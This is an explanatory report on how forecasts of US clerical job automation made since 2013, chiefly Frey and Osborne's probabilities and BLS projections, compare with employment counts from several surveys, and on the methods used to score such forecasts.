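# How forecasts of clerical job automation made since 2013 compare with what happened

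## What counts as clerical work, and how can a forecast about it be checked?

Clerical work is office work that records, files, schedules, types or checks information, such as the work of secretaries, data-entry clerks and bookkeepers. Since 2013, forecasts of how computers and artificial intelligence (AI) would affect these jobs have come from academics, consultancies, surveys of employers and government statisticians. Enough of the target dates have passed to compare many of these forecasts with employment records. Most of the usable records come from the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) counts workers by detailed occupation and also publishes ten-year projections. The comparison depends on which workers count as clerks and whether the forecast made a claim that job counts could contradict.

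### The occupations

US agencies sort jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), a list that gives each occupation a six-digit code. The first two digits mark one of 23 major groups, and most clerical jobs fall in group 43, "Office and Administrative Support Occupations". The table condenses the definitions that the White House Office of Management and Budget (2017) issued for the list's 2018 edition.

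| Occupation | SOC code | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive secretaries and executive administrative assistants | 43-6011 | Research, statistical reports and information requests, plus letters, visitors and meetings; may supervise junior clerks |
| Legal secretaries | 43-6012 | Summonses, motions, subpoenas and other legal papers |
| Medical secretaries | 43-6013 | Appointments, patients' bills, medical charts |
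| Secretaries, except legal, medical and executive ("general secretaries") | 43-6014 | Letters, appointments, files, callers |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 43-3031 | Calculating, posting and verifying figures for financial records |
| Data entry keyers | 43-9021 | Keying data into a device and verifying it |
| Word processors and typists | 43-9022 | Typing letters, reports and forms from drafts or recordings |
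| General office clerks | 43-9061 | A mixture too varied for any other category: telephones, typing, filing, some bookkeeping |

A single forecast for "secretaries" averages over jobs with quite different prospects. According to BLS's *Secretaries and Administrative Assistants*, the four types of secretary together held about 3.5 million jobs in 2024, of which general secretaries held 1.9 million and medical secretaries 850,000. BLS projects growth for medical secretaries and attributes it mainly to the growth of healthcare, which has little to do with office software.

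The SOC classifies workers by their duties, not their job titles. A worker who fits two occupations goes into the one that requires more skill or, if the skill is equal, the one that takes up more of their working time. So a secretary who takes on other duties as typing work disappears can stop being counted as a secretary while staying in the same job.

Group 43 is also wider than the word "clerical" suggests. It includes customer service representatives, bank tellers, hotel desk clerks, ambulance dispatchers, meter readers and mail carriers. BLS counted 21.8 million jobs in the group in May 2018, and only 3.5 million of them were secretaries' jobs. The group's boundaries also change. The *Stockers and Order Fillers* entry in O*NET OnLine, the government's public database of tasks and skills, replaces an old group 43 code for order fillers with a code in group 53, transport and material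 moving. A comparison of the group's totals from before and after that change will count reclassified warehouse jobs as lost office jobs.

### Three counts of the same workers

**The employer survey** (officially Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, or OEWS) collects the number of full-time and part-time employees in each occupation from workplaces outside farming. It leaves out the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and unpaid family workers, so it misses freelance bookkeepers. Its strength is its size. According to BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, one set of estimates draws on 1.1 million workplaces that account for about 57 per cent of US employment.

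BLS reaches that size by surveying a new batch of workplaces every six months and combining six batches, three years' worth, into each annual estimate. The May 2023 figures include answers from as far back as November 2020. BLS rescales the older answers to the current number of jobs, but it assumes that each occupation's share of an industry's employment changes slowly. If insurers had dismissed half their data-entry keyers in January 2023, only one of the six batches behind the May 2023 estimate would reflect the cut, then three in May 2024, five in May 2025, and all six only in May 2026. A correct forecast of a sudden collapse could therefore look wrong for a couple of years.

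Changes in method also make OEWS estimates harder to compare over time. Before November 2017, many employers sorted their own staff into occupations printed on a form. Since then, employers have reported job titles and duties, and BLS staff have assigned the occupations. BLS's *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program* (2021) describes the May 2019 and May 2020 estimates as hybrids of two editions of the SOC. The May 2021 estimates were the first based entirely on the new edition, and they also introduced a new statistical model. A comparison of 2013 with 2023 spans all these changes. BLS "does not encourage the use of OEWS data for time-series analysis", but researchers use the data this way because no other regular US source covers so many occupations in such detail.

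**The household survey** (the Current Population Survey, or CPS) collects data from people rather than employers. It samples about 60,000 households a month and covers civilians aged 16 and over, including the self-employed. According to BLS's *Historical comparability of occupation and industry data from the Current Population Survey*, it counts each person once, under a sole or main job. A school secretary who is also on a shop's payroll as its bookkeeper counts as one secretary in the household survey, but as a secretary's job and a bookkeeping clerk's job in the employer survey. The household survey has a much smaller sample and a shorter list of occupations than the employer survey, and its data series also has breaks. In January 2020 it adopted a new classification and introduced a faulty check of people's occupations against their education. According to BLS's *Corrections to Current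 Population Survey Estimates for January through July 2020* (2020), correcting the check lowered that January's figure for office and administrative support by 92,000 people, or 0.6 per cent.

**The National Employment Matrix** is a table of jobs by industry and occupation that BLS assembles from other surveys as the basis for its projections. BLS's *Employment Projections*, a chapter of the agency's handbook of methods, gives the recipe. For most jobs, employment in occupation $o$ is

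$$E_o = \sum_i E_i \, s_{o,i}$$

where $E_i$ is the number of jobs in industry $i$, from a separate payroll survey, and $s_{o,i}$ is the occupation's share of that industry's jobs, from the employer survey. BLS then adds the self-employed, most farm workers and private household workers from the household survey, treating each person as one job. To project ten years ahead it forecasts each industry's total and changes the shares where its economists expect, say, software to take over a task. The matrix covers more workers than the employer survey does, but it inherits that survey's slowness. It is also the natural yardstick for BLS's own projections, because scoring them against a different count would mix errors of forecasting with differences of coverage.

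### Four statements that all pass for forecasts

Take an invented occupation, the ledger clerk, in a country with 10 million jobs. In 2020 it has 100,000 ledger clerks. They spend 60 per cent of their time copying invoices into ledgers and the rest chasing suppliers about invoices that do not add up. That year four publications appear:

- A computer scientist puts the probability that software could do the whole job at 0.95.
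- An economist finds that an existing tool halves the time that copying takes, so 60 per cent of the work is "exposed".
- A survey finds that 40 per cent of employers expect to have fewer ledger clerks by 2030.
- The statistics office projects 80,000 ledger clerks in 2030.

Newspapers could fairly report all four as bad news for ledger clerks, and all four could be sound at once. Suppose there are 90,000 ledger clerks in 2030. The statistics office's projection would have been 10,000 too low. The computer scientist's 0.95 is about what software can do, whether or not employers buy it, so the headcount neither confirms nor refutes it. The economist's finding implies that each ledger takes 70 per cent of the old time, so the workload of 2020 would need 70,000 clerks. But if cheaper bookkeeping leads firms to keep 30 per cent more ledgers, the country would need 91,000. A national headcount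 cannot show whether the 40 per cent of employers cut staff, because others may have hired, so somebody would have to go back to the same firms.

Much of the academic literature makes the computer scientist's or the economist's kind of statement. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the development of AI, reviewed the methods used and found that most assess whether AI could do a task in principle, leaving aside cost, incentives and the reorganisation of work. Many do not distinguish between AI doing a task outright and AI speeding it up, and only surveys of experts give dates. In the best-known study, from 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne began by asking AI researchers whether 70 occupations could be fully automated, but not whether anyone would automate them.

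Such ratings can be tested. If software displaces clerks, occupations with high scores should on the whole shrink more than occupations with low ones. This test assumes that the scores were meant as a guide to employment, which some of their creators would dispute. A poor result is therefore evidence against using the scores to predict employment, but it is little evidence about the technical judgement behind them.

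### The older idea any new score has to beat

In 2003, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane proposed a way to predict which jobs computers would take over. Epoch AI considers their paper arguably the first attempt in economics to measure how automatable tasks are. The paper called a task routine if a worker could accomplish it "by following explicit rules", and contrasted such tasks with problem-solving and complex communication. Posting figures to a ledger is routine in this sense, while calming an angry supplier is not. In their model, computers replace labour in routine tasks and make labour in non-routine tasks more productive. They scored jobs from ratings in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the predecessor of O*NET, and the model's predictions matched the evidence on demand for labour. The measure is dated because AI can now do many of the tasks it classed as non-routine,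 but it remains the obvious baseline for testing later forecasts. A score from 2013 or 2023 that predicts only that rule-following office jobs will shrink adds nothing to the 2003 forecast.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest test is whether employment rose or fell as forecast. This is a weak test in a growing economy, where a forecaster who always predicts growth will usually be right. It also ignores the size of the change. According to BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the agency predicted the direction correctly for 86 per cent of occupational groups between 2014 and 2024, but employment grew by 12.9 per cent over the decade against a projected 6.5 per cent.

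Size of error can mean the gap in jobs, or that gap as a percentage of the actual figure (10,000 out of 90,000, or 11 per cent, for the ledger clerks). Either way the number mixes two mistakes, one about the occupation and one about the whole economy. Employment shares mostly separate them. With $\hat{E}_o$ and $\hat{E}$ for the forecast jobs in the occupation and in the economy, and $E_o$ and $E$ for the actual ones, the absolute error in employment share, in percentage points, is

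$$100 \times \left| \frac{\hat{E}_o}{\hat{E}} - \frac{E_o}{E} \right|$$

Suppose the statistics office forecast about 80,000 clerks among 10.5 million total jobs in 2030, and the country had 90,000 among 11.25 million. The forecast share was 0.76 per cent and the actual share 0.80 per cent, an error of about 0.04 percentage points. The forecast was 10,000 clerks too low mostly because the office underestimated total employment.

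Whether an error of 0.04 points is small depends on how well a simple forecast would have done. BLS has few other occupational projections to compare its own with, because most derive from its own, so it uses what its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* calls a naïve model. For occupations this is the constant-share baseline, which assumes that every occupation keeps its base-year share of all jobs. It would have kept ledger clerks at 1.0 per cent, an error of 0.20 points, compared with the statistics office's 0.04. BLS adds up such errors over all occupations and treats the forecast with the lower total as the more accurate.

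A trend baseline, which assumes that the change of previous years continues, is often harder to beat. BLS uses a version of it for industries, fitting a straight line to the ten years before the projection. If the number of ledger clerks had been falling steadily from 120,000 in 2010, the line would reach 80,000 in 2030, so it would match the statistics office's decent forecast exactly. For occupations in long decline, which include several clerical ones, this comparison shows whether a forecast improved on extending the past decade's trend. It requires ten years of comparable data, which the employer survey does not readily provide.

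Ranking skill suits scores that carry no date and no number of jobs. Put the occupations in order of forecast decline, put them in order of actual decline, and compare the two orders. Spearman's rank correlation does this in one figure:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of occupations and $d_i$ the difference between occupation $i$'s two ranks. (The formula assumes no ties.) It gives 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for a complete reversal; with four occupations, one swap of neighbours brings it down to 0.8. The choice of occupations matters a great deal. Across the whole economy a score can do well just by placing clerks below nurses, which the routine-task measure also does. Telling typists from medical secretaries is harder, and more useful to a typist.

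Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 90 per cent probability happen about nine times in ten. Checking this requires forecasts for many occupations, a deadline, and an agreed definition of the event. A 90 per cent probability that an occupation will be automated is easily mistaken for a forecast that it will lose 90 per cent of its jobs. Projections of job numbers are well calibrated if occupations forecast to shrink by a fifth shrink by about a fifth on average.

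Two practical problems affect all of these tests. The first is that the SOC may change between forecast and outcome, so someone has to decide which old occupation matches which new one. When BLS scored its 2012–22 projections, it kept only exact one-to-one matches, which dropped some jobs from the comparison. For 2014–24 it built a mapping that included every occupation. The second problem is the choice of end year. According to *Evaluating BLS Projections* (2005), the error in a projection for a single year may reflect events peculiar to that year, above all a recession, and BLS assumes full employment in every target year. BLS never scored its 2010–20 projections because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. If a forecast has no end year, whoever scores it has to choose one, already knowing how each year turned out.

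## What happened to clerical employment after 2013?

Between 2012 and 2025 the United States added about 25 million jobs but lost more than a million in three of its largest clerical occupations. The table gives counts from the National Employment Matrix, which includes the self-employed. The total for 2012 comes from Richards and Terkanian (2013), *Occupational employment projections to 2022*, and the 2025 column comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines*.

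| Occupation | Jobs in 2012 (thousands) | Jobs in 2025 (thousands) | Change | Per 1,000 US jobs, 2012 | Per 1,000 US jobs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General office clerks | 2,983.5 | 2,600.0 | −13% | 20.5 | 15.3 |
| General secretaries | 2,324.4 | 1,889.8 | −19% | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,799.8 | 1,532.4 | −15% | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| All jobs | 145,400 | 170,280.8 | +17% | | |

The three occupations shrank by between 1.1 and 1.6 per cent a year, slowly enough for retirements and resignations to absorb most of the losses. The fall was larger relative to total employment. If the occupations had kept their 2012 share of all jobs, they would have had 8.3 million jobs in 2025 instead of 6.0 million. A forecast of decline was therefore right for all three, but a forecast that half of these jobs would be gone by the mid-2020s was wrong by a wide margin.

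### A decline older than the forecasts

Bookkeeping clerks were losing jobs well before 2013. A BLS handbook chapter, *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, gives their number in 2006 as 2,114,000. The occupation lost 15 per cent of its jobs in the six years to 2012 and another 15 per cent over the next thirteen years. The recession explains some of the faster decline before 2012. By BLS's count, total US employment fell from 150.3 million in 2007 to 141.9 million in 2010. By 2012 the total had recovered to within about 3 per cent of its 2007 level, but bookkeeping employment had not recovered.

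The slowdown is clearer for data-entry keyers, because a yearly series exists. *Employed full time*, in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's public database, FRED, draws on the household survey and covers only full-time employees. It shows that the number of data-entry keyers fell from 514,000 in 2000 to 464,000 in 2003, 235,000 in 2013 and 180,000 in 2025. The average decline was 6.6 per cent a year from 2003 to 2013 and 2.2 per cent a year afterwards.

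A baseline that extended the 2003–2013 trend would have overstated the decline in keyers, the occupation that seemed most certain to disappear. A straight line through the 2003 and 2013 figures reaches zero in 2023. Extending the percentage rate of decline instead gives about 104,000 full-time keyers in 2025, far below the actual 180,000.

### Secretaries, and the one clerical job that grew

Employment trends differed greatly among the four kinds of secretary. In the next table, the 2024 figures come from BLS, and the 2002 total comes from the Department of Labor's *Employment by major occupational group* (2004). The middle column uses undated counts, apparently BLS's for 2019, from *Secretaries*, a page on the careers website Firsthand. The figure for general secretaries in that column is the page's rounded total minus the other three kinds.

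| Kind of secretary (thousands of jobs) | 2002 | About 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,975 | about 2,200 | 1,944 |
| Executive | 1,526 | 593 | 503 |
| Legal | 264 | 172 | 156 |
| Medical | 339 | 623 | 850 |
| All four | 4,104 | about 3,600 | 3,453 |
| All US jobs | 144,014 | 162,800 | 169,956 |

Executive and general secretaries together held 3.50 million jobs in 2002 and 2.45 million in 2024, a fall of 30 per cent. Combining the two categories removes most of the distortion caused by a change in classification, which accounts for much of the apparent contrast between a two-thirds fall in executive secretaries' jobs and steady employment among general secretaries. In 2002 the executive category was called "executive secretaries and administrative assistants". It is now called "executive secretaries and executive administrative assistants", and ordinary administrative assistants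 are counted with the general secretaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics*, a history of the employer survey, dates the move to the newer classification to 2010–12. This is probably why general secretaries appear to have gained 350,000 jobs between 2002 and 2012.

The number of medical secretaries rose, and their share of all secretaries' jobs grew from 8 per cent in 2002 to 25 per cent in 2024. Total employment of secretaries has fallen by about 4 per cent since about 2019, or roughly 13 per cent if medical secretaries are excluded. A forecast for secretaries as a single group can therefore look too pessimistic even if it was right about the other three kinds.

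Employment of medical secretaries has certainly grown, but its recent growth is suspiciously fast. O*NET OnLine gives BLS's figure for 2022 as 696,600, and the matrix figure for 2024 was 850,000. The employer survey, which should give a slightly lower number because it excludes the self-employed, reached 961,610 in May 2025, which would mean growth of 38 per cent in three years. BLS expects healthcare and social assistance as a whole to grow by 8.4 per cent in the ten years to 2034, so the expansion of hospitals and clinics cannot explain such a rapid rise. Either medical employers began to use far more secretaries for the same amount of care, or they and the BLS staff who code their answers began to put workers in this category who would previously have been classified elsewhere, possibly as receptionists or general secretaries in clinics. If some would have been classified as general secretaries,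 part of the loss in that category is also due to reclassification.

The household survey seems to show a much steeper fall than the matrix, in which the four kinds of secretary together fell by 16 per cent between 2002 and 2024. The Associated Press' *A grim job outlook meets a scrappy workforce* (2026) reported that the survey had about 3.5 million secretaries and administrative assistants in 2004 and 2.1 million in 2024, a drop of 40 per cent. The two figures probably do not cover the same people, because the survey changed its list of occupations in 2020. Separate Census Bureau household data, republished in Data USA's *Secretaries and administrative assistants, except legal, medical, and executive*, show 2.2 million general secretaries alone in 2023, so the survey's 2.1 million may leave some kinds out.

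### Data-entry keyers, counted three ways

The sources differ even more on the number of data-entry keyers. The employer survey's estimate fell from 339,010 in May 2003 (BLS, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*) to 127,080 in May 2025, the latest available (BLS, *Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The household series is consistently larger, although it should be smaller because it counts only full-time employees.

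| Year | Employer survey, all employees (thousands) | Household survey, full-time employees only (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 339 | 464 |
| 2011 | 211 | 280 |
| 2021 | 147 | 195 |
| 2023 | 154 | 185 |
| 2025 | 127 | 180 |
| Change, 2003–25 | −63% | −61% |

The Census Bureau's household data include part-timers and give a higher figure again. Data USA's *Data entry keyers* has 375,267 in 2014 and 287,688 in 2024, about twice the employer count. (The page calls the difference, −23.3 per cent, an average annual rate. It is the change over the whole decade.)

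The household survey counts each person once, so second jobs would push its figure down, and the full-time series excludes self-employed keyers. That leaves differences in how the job is described. A woman who spends most of her day keying insurance claims may well tell an interviewer that she does data entry, while her employer's payroll lists her as a claims clerk. Both descriptions are correct, but a forecast of the number of data-entry jobs in 2025 could be out by 100 per cent or nearly exact, depending on whether the scorer uses the workers' descriptions or the employers'.

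In both series in the table, the number of data-entry keyers fell by almost the same proportion, about three-fifths, over 22 years, despite two changes of occupational codes and a new method of estimation. This decline is therefore one of the best-established facts about clerical employment, although the actual number of keyers is uncertain.

Word processors and typists are now even rarer. BLS put their number at 40,400 in its 2025 employment matrix, or about one US job in 4,200, and at 35,010 in its employer survey.

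### Which comparisons survive the breaks

In its May 2021 edition, the employer survey finished moving to the 2018 occupational codes and adopted a new estimation method. The new method uses answers from similar workplaces to fill in data for every workplace that BLS did not sample or that did not reply. Both changes carry over to the matrix and distort some comparisons more than others.

- General office clerks, bookkeeping clerks and data-entry keyers kept their own categories. Their long-run changes are usable, though a difference of two or three per cent across 2021 could be an effect of the new method.
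- Executive and general secretaries are comparable across 2010–12 only when added together. Medical secretaries are safe for direction but not for precise growth.
- The total for the whole office group is not comparable across the change of codes. Matrix employment in the group fell from 22.5 million in 2012 to 19.3 million in 2024, but warehouse order fillers left the group in between. The employer survey has the same trouble: the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions republished BLS's national figure of 22.0 million for May 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024) has the lower one in its title. Nobody should read that gap as 3.5 million automated clerks.
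- Employer-survey estimates from May 2021 onwards share one set of codes and one broad method, which makes them the best basis for judging what has happened recently.

The employer survey counted 1,566,960 bookkeeping clerks in May 2016 and 1,373,680 in May 2025, a fall of 12 per cent in nine years. That fits the matrix's 15 per cent fall over thirteen years reasonably well. The matrix's count is about a tenth higher, as one would expect of an occupation with many freelancers.

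### The pandemic and after

Total US employment fell 6 per cent, from 162.8 million in 2019 to 153.5 million in 2020, and had passed its 2019 level by 2022. Over the same period, the number of full-time data-entry keyers in the household series fell 11 per cent, from 203,000 to 180,000. It recovered to 195,000 in 2021 but fell back to 180,000 by 2025. The size of the 2020 fall is uncertain because a new occupational list was introduced that January, around the start of the pandemic, but it is clearer that the number did not return to 203,000.

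The employer survey is nearly useless for dating the pandemic's effect. Its May 2021 estimate pooled answers from November 2018 to May 2021, so a large part of the data predates the pandemic. The survey is suited to comparing years that are far apart, and checking a forecast for 2020 or 2021 against it needs a wide margin of error.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) employer survey estimated that there were 147,170 data-entry keyers in May 2021 and 154,230 in May 2023, an odd rise after two decades of decline. Given the published sampling error, a rise of that size is only mildly surprising, but the estimate for Texas alone went from 16,240 to 23,780, which is more than the whole national increase. One or a few large employers could account for that. BLS surveys the largest workplaces only once every three years, so an unusual response from one of them stays in the estimates until it is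 surveyed again.

The count then fell by 18 per cent in two years, to 127,080 in May 2025. Most of this drop probably happened because the Texas bulge disappeared. The household series fell by only 3 per cent between 2023 and 2025, and the employer survey's count fell by 3.6 per cent a year from 2021 to 2025, close to the 3.5 per cent a year between May 2011 and May 2021. The timing of the drop could suggest an effect of ChatGPT, since five of the six batches of answers behind the 2025 estimate came after its release in November 2022, but the count was already falling at about the same rate in the decade before 2021.

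The wider office and administrative support group gives more reliable evidence of recent decline. Its share of total employment fell from 12.2 per cent in May 2023 to 11.4 per cent in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. The number of jobs fell by about 4 per cent, to 17.75 million. Both dates are after the change of codes, so the reclassification of order fillers did not contribute to the decline.

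The latest year of the matrix suggests that the decline sped up somewhat. Employment of general secretaries fell by 2.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025, compared with an average of 1.5 per cent a year between 2012 and 2024. Employment of customer service representatives, who also belong to the office group, fell by 5.3 per cent, from 2.81 million to 2.67 million, while total employment grew by 0.2 per cent. One year is weak evidence, but the employer survey is slow to register change and would show only part of any real change in 2025. The unemployment rate among office and administrative workers, which comes from the household survey and has no such lag, was 4 per cent in June 2026, up from 3.6 per cent a year before, according to the Daily Herald. It was still below the rate for all workers.

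### Pay

Falling numbers did not bring falling wages. The employer survey's figures for May 2025 cover all eight occupations:

| Occupation | Employees, May 2025 | Median hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Executive secretaries | 459,910 | $36.82 |
| Legal secretaries | 156,280 | $26.72 |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1,373,680 | $24.36 |
| Word processors and typists | 35,010 | $23.69 |
| General secretaries | 1,706,790 | $22.86 |
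| Medical secretaries | 961,610 | $22.08 |
| General office clerks | 2,464,940 | $21.64 |
| Data-entry keyers | 127,080 | $19.88 |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $24.51 |

The median wage of data-entry keyers rose by 16 per cent between May 2021 and May 2025, before adjusting for inflation. Secretaries' pay has fallen slightly relative to that of other workers. Their median was $34,660 a year in May 2010, almost exactly the median for all jobs two years later. According to the BLS, it was $48,310 in May 2025, about 5 per cent below the $50,980 median for all jobs.

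Some of that slippage comes from the changing mix of secretaries. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the median wage of each of the four kinds rose by 2.7 to 3.1 per cent, close to the 3.0 per cent for all jobs. The median for all secretaries rose by only 1.8 per cent because the kind that was growing, medical secretaries, is the lowest paid.

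## Did Frey and Osborne's 2013 probabilities pick out the clerical jobs that shrank?

Frey and Osborne's probabilities were a poor guide to which clerical jobs would shrink. Frey and Osborne rated clerical work as a whole likely to be automated, and it did shrink relative to other jobs. But they gave medical secretaries, whose numbers grew, the same 0.81 probability as typists, few of whom are left. Two economists who tested the probabilities against US employment found no clear sign that the probabilities improved on the older rule that routine office jobs decline.

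### How Frey and Osborne made the probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from the routine-task model of 2003 but argued that machine learning had made it outdated. Programmers no longer had to write down every rule, because software could find patterns in large datasets. They argued that computers could therefore take over almost any task, routine or not, if there was enough data about it. The exceptions were three "engineering bottlenecks": perception and manipulation (such as handling irregular objects in cluttered places), creative intelligence, and social intelligence.

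Frey and Osborne then drew on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department to find examples of jobs that computers could and could not do. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the O*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and marked each one 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, and 0 if not. They assumed that the necessary "big data" would be available, allowed for some simplification of the tasks, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about. They marked 37 of the 70 occupations as 1.

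Next they described every occupation by nine O*NET ratings, chosen to represent the bottlenecks:

- finger dexterity, manual dexterity, and how often the job means working in cramped spaces;
- originality, and knowledge of the fine arts;
- social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

To get from 70 labels to 702 probabilities they used a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical method that assumes that similar cases tend to have similar answers. It gives each occupation, with its nine ratings $x$, a hidden automatability value $f(x)$ and converts that value into a probability:

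$$P(\text{automatable} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f(x)}}$$

An occupation whose ratings resemble those of jobs marked 1 gets a high $f$, and an $f$ of 4.6 gives a probability of 0.99. An occupation unlike any of the 70 gets an $f$ near zero and a probability near one half. The method can also override a label, as it did for waiters. The group had marked them as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 0.94 because their ratings looked like those of jobs marked 1.

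To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne fitted it to a random half of the 70 occupations, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. The average score was 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that the classifier would correctly rank a random job marked 1 against a random job marked 0 about nine times in ten. A simpler linear model scored 0.827. The check shows that the nine ratings can reproduce the group's opinions, but not that those opinions were right, because it used no employment figures.

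After estimating the probabilities, Frey and Osborne calculated that 47 per cent of US jobs in 2010 were in occupations with a probability above 0.7, which they called high risk. That share depends heavily on the cut-off. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated it for employees only and got 64 per cent with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 per cent with 0.7 and 31 per cent with 0.9. A cut-off of 0.9 would also have taken executive secretaries, medical secretaries and typists off the high-risk list.

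### The clerical scores beside the job counts

The paper's appendix ranks all 702 occupations from least to most automatable. The next table shows the scores for the eight clerical occupations alongside the changes in employment from the previous section. The periods differ because the usable employment counts cover different years for different occupations.

| Occupation | Probability | Rank (702 = most automatable) | Change in jobs |
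|---|---|---|---|
| Data-entry keyers | 0.99 | 691 | −40% (employer survey, 2011–25); −23% (household survey, full-time, 2013–25) |
| Legal secretaries | 0.98 | 672 | −9% (about 2019–24) |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 0.98 | 671 | −15% (2012–25) |
| General secretaries | 0.96 | 634 | −19% (2012–25) |
| General office clerks | 0.96 | 629 | −13% (2012–25) |
| Executive secretaries | 0.86 | 490 | −15% (about 2019–24) |
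| Medical secretaries | 0.81 | 447 | +36% (about 2019–24) |
| Word processors and typists | 0.81 | 442 | 40,400 jobs left in 2025 |

All eight occupations score above the 0.7 line, so the high-risk label covers the one that grew as well as those that declined. Data-entry keyers have the highest score and the steepest measured fall, but this is weak evidence that the probabilities could predict declines. Keyers were the only one of the eight that the workshop group had labelled by hand, and their numbers had already been falling fast in the decade before the paper, so the trend alone would have put them at the top.

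The four kinds of secretary make a cleaner comparison because counts exist for all of them over the same period. Frey and Osborne gave legal secretaries a probability of 0.98, general secretaries 0.96, executive secretaries 0.86 and medical secretaries 0.81. Between about 2019 and 2024, executive secretaries lost the largest share of their jobs, followed by general secretaries, who lost about 12 per cent, and then legal secretaries. Medical secretaries ranked last, as the probabilities implied, but the other three ranked in the reverse of the predicted order. Spearman's rank correlation is 0.2. That figure is uncertain because it rests on four occupations, one of the counts is rounded, and there is some doubt about how employers classify medical secretaries, but it gives no support to the idea that the gap between 0.86 and 0.98 was meaningful.

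Much of this comes from how Frey and Osborne built the scores. Seven of the 70 occupations they labelled are office and administrative jobs: data-entry keyers, file clerks, switchboard operators, credit clerks, human resources assistants, meter readers and couriers. They labelled all seven 1, meaning automatable, so the classifier had no example of an office job that computers could not do. The nine ratings measure what might protect a job from machines, and most clerical jobs score low on originality and persuasion. About four-fifths of the office occupations in the appendix got a probability of 0.7 or higher.

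The method also treats each occupation in isolation. Supervisors of office workers got 0.014, which ranked them among the safest occupations in the country, although automating the clerks would leave them few people to supervise. None of the ratings measures demand, so the method could not account for hiring by clinics and hospitals. It missed growth outside the office too. Personal care aides got 0.74, a high-risk score, but Coelli and Borland found that their number nearly doubled between 2013 and 2018, from 1.14 million to more than 2 million.

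### Whether the scores beat the routine-task rule

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, ran the most careful test of the scores. They accepted that Frey and Osborne had not tried to forecast job counts, and asked only whether occupations with higher probabilities did worse than others. For 701 occupations they took the percentage change in employment from 2013 to 2018, $g_o$, and fitted

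$$g_o = \alpha + \beta p_o + \gamma_{c(o)} + \varepsilon_o$$

where $p_o$ is the 2013 probability, $\gamma_{c(o)}$ is an adjustment for the occupation's broad category and $\varepsilon_o$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. Large occupations counted for more than small ones. If the scores contain useful information, $\beta$ should be clearly negative.

| What the equation includes | Effect of the probability, $\beta$ (standard error) | Share of variation explained |
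|---|---|---|
| Probability only | −6.59 (2.40) | 2.4% |
| Routine categories only | | 8.2% |
| Probability and routine categories | −2.69 (2.85) | 8.4% |

With the probability as the only predictor, occupations with higher scores grew less over the five years, and the relationship is unlikely to be chance. The fitted line falls from 13 per cent growth at a score of 0 by about 6.6 percentage points at a score of 1, so it still implies growth of about 6.5 per cent for an occupation with the data-entry keyers' score of 0.99. Jobs in the high-risk group as a whole grew by about 7.4 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent for the rest.

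The categories in the second and third rows come from the 2003 routine-task approach. Coelli and Borland sorted occupations into routine or non-routine and cognitive or manual, and in practice "routine cognitive" meant office and sales jobs. Those jobs grew by about 1 per cent in five years, while the other three categories grew by 11 to 12 per cent. Once the equation includes the categories, the estimated effect of the probability shrinks to −2.69, with a standard error larger than 2.69. The categories alone explained more than three times as much as Frey and Osborne's probabilities did, and adding the probabilities to the categories improved the fit by 0.2 percentage points.

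The third row is the most relevant to clerks because it tests only whether the probability separates jobs within a category. At −2.69, five-year growth would differ by only half a percentage point between typists, scored 0.81, and data-entry keyers, scored 0.99. The data are compatible with anything from about −8 to +3, but even at −8 the difference would be only a point and a half.

Two further checks gave similar results. Over 2010–18 the effect of the probability was −7.05 (standard error 3.87) by itself and +1.90 (4.73) when the categories were included. Coelli and Borland also replaced the categories with a finer index of how routine each occupation's tasks are, which was available for 666 occupations. The probability's effect then shrank to −1.59 (4.19). The index had a clear effect as the only predictor, but its effect also became uncertain when the probability was included, because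 the two measures overlap so much. By Frey and Osborne's estimates, 81 per cent of jobs in routine cognitive occupations were at high risk, against 12 per cent of those in non-routine cognitive ones.

The test covers only five years and ends before ChatGPT's release. Within that period, the result undercuts Frey and Osborne's main reason for building a new measure, which was that routine-task models could no longer predict how computers would affect jobs.

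Coelli and Borland traced the problem to the 70 labels. The group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, advising management and designing accounting systems. The group also assumed the availability of big data, which left out the work of getting information, a real part of many jobs. Of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations marked as automatable, 12 had average or higher ratings for that work. Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, yet occupations that need more of it tend to have higher probabilities. Jobs with the lowest dexterity and cramped-space ratings did grow more slowly, as the bottleneck theory would suggest, but that may just reflect the decline of office work.

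Wolters (2020), in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, similarly argued that the many later studies that applied the scores or labels to other countries all rest on the same 70 judgements, which assume that the data already exist. This objection has more force for taxi drivers than for bookkeepers, whose records were largely digital by 2013. The clerical labels are among the more plausible ones, but they are weak as forecasts because employers did not drop workers at any predictable speed once software could do their work.

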